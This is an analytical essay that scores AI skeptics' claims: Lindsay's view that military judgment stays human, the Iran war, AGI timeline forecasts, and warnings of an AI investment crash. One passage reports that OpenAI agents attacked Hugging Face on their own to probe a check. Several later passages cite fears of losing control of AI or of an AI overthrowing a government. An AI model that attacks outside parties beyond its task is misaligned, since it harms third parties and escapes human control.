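Lindsay's argument about war goes back to *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), a paper he wrote with Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto. They start from a standard idea in economics that when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. They regard AI as a cheap source of statistical prediction, which means filling in missing information from available information. Prediction has to be used with good data and judgment, so they expect AI to make people more important in war.

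The skeptics use "judgment" to mean deciding what matters and how much. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates how judgment differs from prediction with the example of an umbrella. An AI system can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

The same division applies to a strike. Let p be the probability that a building is a military site, V the value of destroying it if it is, and H the harm done if it is not. Leaving aside other costs, a commander who weighs these against each other should strike only if

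p × V > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as requiring p to be greater than H / (V + H). If the commander considers the harm nine times as important as the gain, the building must be at least 90 percent likely to be military. If the harm is 99 times as important, the threshold is 99 percent. Two commanders could therefore receive the same 95 percent estimate and make opposite decisions without either misunderstanding it. Better sensors and models improve p. They don't reveal how much a nation should value the lives of the people inside.

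Goldfarb and Lindsay thought AI's need for relevant data and clear goals would cause more trouble for armies than for businesses. A delivery company has clear goals and can learn from millions of similar past deliveries. A military may have little relevant data about its next enemy, and its leaders may disagree about their goals.

In November 2025, Lindsay applied this argument to the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can do much of the observing, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data. But he argued that judgment guides the whole cycle and "remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age." He explained this by quoting the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn." In Lindsay's view, a language model cannot make real moral or institutional commitments and risks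 nothing in a war.

### What people decided in Iran

By public accounts, people made the major decisions in Operation Epic Fury. President Trump chose to go to war. Analysts and officers had built the lists of fixed targets, and military lawyers could review them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that people approved the Minab strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. David Petraeus, a retired general, also said he believed a person had made the final decision.

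So Lindsay's description of military practice was accurate for this campaign, but it is not very reassuring. Keeping a person in charge ensures that somebody can be held responsible, but it doesn't ensure good decisions. Commanders exercised the kind of judgment he had in mind when they weighed the value of speed against the risk that old intelligence was wrong, and they chose speed.

The boundary between prediction and judgment is also less clear in practice than in the theory. A CSIS article argues that as commanders depend more on AI to analyze information, it will become harder to separate the machine's analysis from the human decision. Maven, for example, reportedly ranked targets by importance. Such a ranking depends on how much weight each kind of target gets, and somebody must have set those weights or let a model infer them. An officer who approves the first 50 targets on the list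 has accepted the value judgments in those weights, perhaps without noticing them.

In cyberspace, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face completed a whole OODA loop without a person directing them, which counts against the idea that machines can't. The attack also illustrates why Lindsay would not want them to. The agents attacked an outside company to learn about a check that apparently didn't exist, and no sensible officer would have thought that worthwhile.

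Earlier tests also found poor judgment in models. Axios described a 2024 essay by Max Lamparth, an AI researcher, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In their simulated war games, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta tended to recommend escalation, arms races and even nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave differently.

Lindsay's claim that technology cannot automate the full military cycle is too vague to score as a forecast, because he gave no date and no test. In one possible test, a model would receive only a political objective and have to set military goals, limits on civilian harm and conditions for stopping. Experienced commanders would then compare its choices with those of a human staff, without knowing which was which. If the commanders preferred the model's choices, that would be strong evidence that it could do the work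 of judgment. But Lindsay could reply that the model still had nothing at stake and was only imitating people who did. Whether he would be right depends on what judgment is, which experience with AI between 2023 and 2026 could not settle.

### Faster strikes and political aims

If judgment matters as much as Lindsay thinks, a military could become much better at hitting targets without getting closer to winning. The war with Iran fits that pattern so far.

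Ya Libnan's *What exactly did the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran achieve?* (2026), an editorial critical of the war, lists the war's apparent objectives as stopping Iran's nuclear program, strengthening regional security and weakening the regime. The agreement under discussion in June put off nuclear talks until Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil leaving the Persian Gulf, and the United States eased sanctions. When the two governments announced a deal in mid-June, Iran declared that it had won "great victories," according to Arab News' *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel* (2026). Governments usually claim victory, so the declaration proves little, but in July Shuker and Milburn's *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) also judged that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace."

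Hindustan Times' *Six months after first strikes, Iran hasn't lost* (2026) reported that by late August the ceasefire had lapsed and Iran could still use its hold on the strait as leverage. Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) found no end in sight, despite Trump's repeated claims of victory. After six months, faster targeting had not achieved the war's main political aims.

AI-assisted targeting may still have been useful, since the United States might have done worse without it and no targeting system can make a government give in. Lindsay had listed "stumbling into long bloody wars that AI fails to win" among the dangers he took more seriously than superintelligence. The Iran war resembles that description, but there is no public evidence that confidence in AI led the United States to start it.

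Weisiger (2025) extends the point to much stronger AI in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House. He argues that the military advantages of AGI would be real but "easy to overstate," partly because a capable enemy avoids being predictable. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and picks by coin flip, an attacker who has to commit before seeing the result will choose the unguarded road half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. In such cases, AGI might find the option with the best odds but could still fail.

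Weisiger gives a similar answer to the argument from speed. Each side adapts to the other's innovations, as both armies in Ukraine did when they countered drones with jammers and nets. Heavy firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so an army with AGI could fight only as fast as factories replaced its losses. And winning battles doesn't guarantee political success. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

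He concedes that cyber operations are where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenseless, partly because it would have no reliable way into systems that are physically cut off from other networks.

Weisiger's argument can't be tested directly yet, because nobody has deployed AGI in a war. The Iran campaign is weak evidence in his favor. He expected many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI, and faster targeting there ran into the political limits he described. But the system used in that campaign helped people plan strikes. An AGI that could also advise on strategy, negotiate or design new weapons might face different limits.

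## Forecasts that AGI was far off and that an AI crash was near

Lindsay's belief that machines can't take over human judgment also led him to make the boldest dated forecast of any skeptic. In November 2025, he put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero." He joked that it was not exactly zero because quantum mechanics also allows a small chance that the planet will turn into a giant baby.

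The other skeptics were less definite. Horowitz and Kahn doubted that superintelligence was imminent, but neither they nor Kannegieter gave a year. Kannegieter cited survey results in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work by 2060 and all labor by some point in the 2100s. He pointed out that even if AGI came ten years later than Aschenbrenner expected, it would still arrive far earlier than those researchers forecast.

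### The dated forecasts on both sides

Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Ten months later, in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. These forecasts are consistent because AGI can be more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then, even if no single later year is as likely as 2027.

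Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* includes several of the shorter statements made by the heads of AI companies. It also covers the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of computer scientists, economists, AI researchers and people in industry. The panel considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own.

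| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | What the AI would have to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | As soon as 2027 | Complex knowledge work, at least as well as people | Not yet due |
| Cited August 2024 | Surveyed AI researchers | 50% chance by 2060 | Complex knowledge work such as AI research | Not yet due |
| Cited August 2024 | Surveyed AI researchers | 50% chance in the 2100s | All human labor | Not yet due |
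| Late 2024 | Elon Musk | By the end of 2025 | Be more intelligent than any single human | Failed |
| Early 2025 | Dario Amodei | 2026 or 2027 | Be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Not yet due |
| Early 2025 | Sam Altman | "Probably" before Trump's term ends in January 2029 | AGI, not further defined | Not yet due |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Most likely in 2027 | Progress from automated coding to superintelligence | Not yet due |
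| September 2025 | Horowitz and Kahn | Not imminent | Match the human mind and learn new things (their bar for AGI) | Too vague to score |
| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 23% chance by 2030 | The rapid scenario described above | Not yet due |
| November 2025 | Jon Lindsay | About zero chance in 2027, 2030 or 2041 | Exceed people in all areas, as a single system | Not yet due |

Musk's forecast is the only one whose deadline has passed. Eleven months later, the best models still couldn't do any of the tasks Epoch AI gave them to the standard it sets for its own employees.

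Some of these seemingly conflicting forecasts could come true together. If a system could do all office work by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner would be right, but Lindsay could still say that it didn't surpass people in every area. Lindsay expected AI to beat people at many specific tasks, as it already did at chess, so an AI proving a famous theorem doesn't contradict his forecast. Altman's forecast is the hardest to settle, because almost any strong model could count as AGI under a loose enough definition.

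On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which could include software as simple as a spam filter. This change in terminology doesn't settle whether the forecasts about AGI were right either. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

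### How a forecast can lose support before its date

A median of 2060 means that the forecaster sees an even chance of the event coming earlier, so AGI in 2030 wouldn't prove it wrong. To see what such a median implies for nearer dates, suppose the chance is the same every year. With a median 36 years away, as it was for Kannegieter's readers in 2024,

chance within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/36)

This gives about 6 percent by the end of 2027 and 28 percent by 2041. Forecasters don't spread their probability so evenly, but the calculation suggests how much Lindsay's forecast differed from the researchers' survey answers that other skeptics quoted. Part of the difference comes from his stricter definition.

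If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would only mildly support Lindsay over someone who gave it even odds. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by then and another gives it 50 percent. Its absence would favor the first person by 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1, while its arrival would favor the second by 50 to 1. Its absence would count more heavily against anyone who had been nearly certain it would arrive.

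Until then, the best evidence comes from events that forecasters expected along the way. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Claude and Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years before that median.

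Researchers who were so far off about mathematics may also be wrong about 2060 for knowledge work. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, and the researchers may still be right about when AI will be able to do work that is harder to check, such as managing a negotiation or judging a source's honesty. Their error is strong evidence about technical work and weaker evidence about everything else. Kannegieter had noted a concern that the survey might lean toward early dates because of who chose to answer it, but on mathematics, at least, the researchers' dates were too late.

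### The steps that *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it includes numbers for each stage. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

At the slower pace, the scenario's events would still happen, but later. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, which would move the first stage of the takeoff to December 2027. The 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 become about 51, which would move the end of the scenario to mid-2029. At 75 percent, the same events would run from about August 2027 to December 2028.

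The individual results were mixed. In the scenario, AI scored 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the written descriptions were on schedule, including the description of agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

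Two of the scenario's own writers gave these grades, although they published their data and their unfavorable results. The verdict on the 2025 predictions is "held in part," because the direction was right but the predicted speed was too high.

Lindsay had complained that extrapolations like this one look precise but rest on "dubious assumptions." He had a point, since the graph that most readers saw with the scenario contained an error, and coding time horizons grew at only 66 percent of the pace it showed. But they grew at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the underlying model.

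Skeptics named fewer intermediate steps that readers could check. Kannegieter did name obstacles, and the one he relied on most, that language models cannot reason, was overcome in a little over two years. In his essay, Lindsay names no event before AGI itself that would make him think AGI more likely, so readers can't learn much about his forecast's accuracy for years.

### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

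Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review is the broadest comparison of forecasts with results. He looked at 18 months of progress and scored forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting political events) and himself.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
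| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
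| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Annualized revenue of frontier AI companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

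That result is a problem for the skeptics who gave commercial motives as a reason to distrust the companies' forecasts. The companies did have those motives, and Musk's forecast for 2025 was badly wrong. But a reader who ignored the companies and relied on superforecasters would have made larger errors during this period.

Todd's explanation of his own mistakes probably applies to others. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on many benchmarks a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size of improvement as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who expects two more points each time will predict 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent, but steady doubling gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

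Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major problem like those in the survey by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted this progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, one of Webster's examples of a skeptic, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy," and the verdict on Marcus for mathematics is "failed."

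Todd's review is limited as evidence. Its result favors the view he had argued for in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and benchmarks cover the kinds of work where AI has improved fastest. He also reports that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters underestimated how quickly models' abilities and customers' spending on them would grow, but they were right that the economy as a whole would take longer to change, which is closer to what Horowitz and Kahn had argued.

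The panel in Gizmodo's article represents the middle view in 2025, between Lindsay's and the companies'. Its members gave the rapid scenario only a 23 percent chance, mostly because they expected bottlenecks outside AI. One wrote that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years." The panel still expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American work hours by 2030 and to be as important as electricity by 2040.

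Gizmodo fairly presents the 23 percent as disagreement with Silicon Valley, but it is also a high probability for such a demanding scenario, every part of which would have to happen within about five years. The institute's earlier forecasters had also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, its experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and its superforecasters expected 2035, but AI did so in July 2025.

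### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues on *AI 2027* have since moved their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo first pushed back his estimate of when AI would be able to program on its own, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had moved slightly earlier again by August.

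On November 5, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put the world five months ahead of their scenario on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given this result less than a 4 percent chance.

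All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

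Good forecasters should move their dates when new evidence arrives. But a change of about a year in less than three months also shows how uncertain the dates are, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's study of Anthropic, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of the overall rate of progress matters so much. Cotra starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, to double overall progress.

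Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labor and the computers used for experiments matter equally, the speedup in labor must be the square of the speedup in methods. To allow for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra used a range of two to three times for methods, which gives four to nine times for labor. She raised this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic employees informally estimated that AI was speeding up their work about 12-fold.

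She concludes that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who formerly led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, is nearly as worried. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, is among those who changed their forecasts and that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

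On November 19, Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The full headline adds that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, but it isn't evidence that Lindsay, Horowitz, Kahn or Plummer has changed position. Some officials were worried before the METR report. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a survey in September in which nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The survey asked about losing control of AI, which respondents could fear without expecting it soon.

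### Who still doubts a 2027 date

Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he published a detailed argument against the new dates, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He thinks the evidence bears on whether AI can automate AI research, but not on whether the resulting AI would then master everything else. A superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data it needs about other fields. This objection is the most relevant to defense, since an AI that improves its own code doesn't automatically learn how a particular general thinks or what a foreign intelligence service is hiding. It also resembles Kannegieter's point about unrecorded expertise.

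Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers anywhere near ten times faster. If it had made them seven times faster, he argues, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its AI. He doubts that anyone at Anthropic would agree to that. His numbers fit a rule in which making everyone s times faster is worth as much as having s² times as many people, so a sevenfold speedup would be worth 49 times the staff.

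OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team to keep the newest AI. Under the same rule, 60 percent of the staff with the newest AI equals the full staff without it, so Tadepalli puts the speedup at about 1.3, the square root of 1/0.6. That is far below seven, but OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a year-old model, rather than with no AI. The figure therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and it describes a different company.

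He also gives evidence for other explanations of the acceleration. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would make sense if AI had made them more productive. In one model he cites, doubling the growth in computing power for experiments would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Google DeepMind also caught up with the leading companies in the fall of 2026 without reporting anything like Anthropic's acceleration, so internal AI may matter less than the new forecasts assume.

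These objections are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but they don't support the older view that AGI was at least decades away. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from resolving the argument about causes.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and more moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that some people are overreacting.

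Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He also predicted that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

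In 2024, Kannegieter quoted a median of 2060 as the ordinary expert view. By November 2026, Erdil was arguing the skeptical side of a public debate with a median of 2040, 20 years earlier, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their probabilities was high enough to require a serious plan. Lindsay's probability of "approximately zero" for 2041 now looks extreme even compared with the forecasts of committed skeptics, although 2041 hasn't arrived and his definition is stricter than theirs.

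### Lindsay's warning of a crash

Lindsay also wrote in the same essay that the world was probably in "the mania phase of an AI bubble" and that a crash "may not be far away." He listed several warning signs, including media hype, soaring company valuations, signs of consumer backlash and heavy spending on data centers whose equipment is very expensive to replace. He feared that a rapid retreat from AI could set off a financial crisis more dangerous to global security than any intelligence explosion.

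The spending he worried about has grown sharply. His essay quoted a Morgan Stanley estimate that cumulative investment in American data centers would reach $3 trillion by 2029. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than that in future spending. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the Morgan Stanley figure. The same article reports that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

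Revenue has grown quickly too. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion around the end of 2025, and Todd put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. This demand weakens any claim that hype alone supports the boom, but it doesn't show that investors will get their money back. Even with no costs, the two companies would need 30 years of revenue at July's rate to equal the $3 trillion. That comparison is crude, because their revenue is still rising and the five builders have many other customers, but it shows how much growth the spending assumes.

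Share prices have been less steady. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the market fell so far in November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. The retreat from AI that Lindsay had in mind would involve companies canceling data centers and customers giving up on the technology, and a fall in share prices does not yet amount to that.

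His warning is "too vague to score" because "not far away" has no date and he didn't say how large a fall would count. A continuing boom doesn't refute it, because investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for it, and fast revenue growth is as common before a crash as in a boom that lasts. A scorable forecast might be that the largest technology companies will cut their combined capital spending by a third in some year before 2030.

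The warning also affects the AGI forecasts, since nearly all the early ones assume that companies will keep buying more computing power. A crash in 2027 would probably delay AGI. Lindsay could then be right about 2030, but because the money ran out rather than for the reason he gave.
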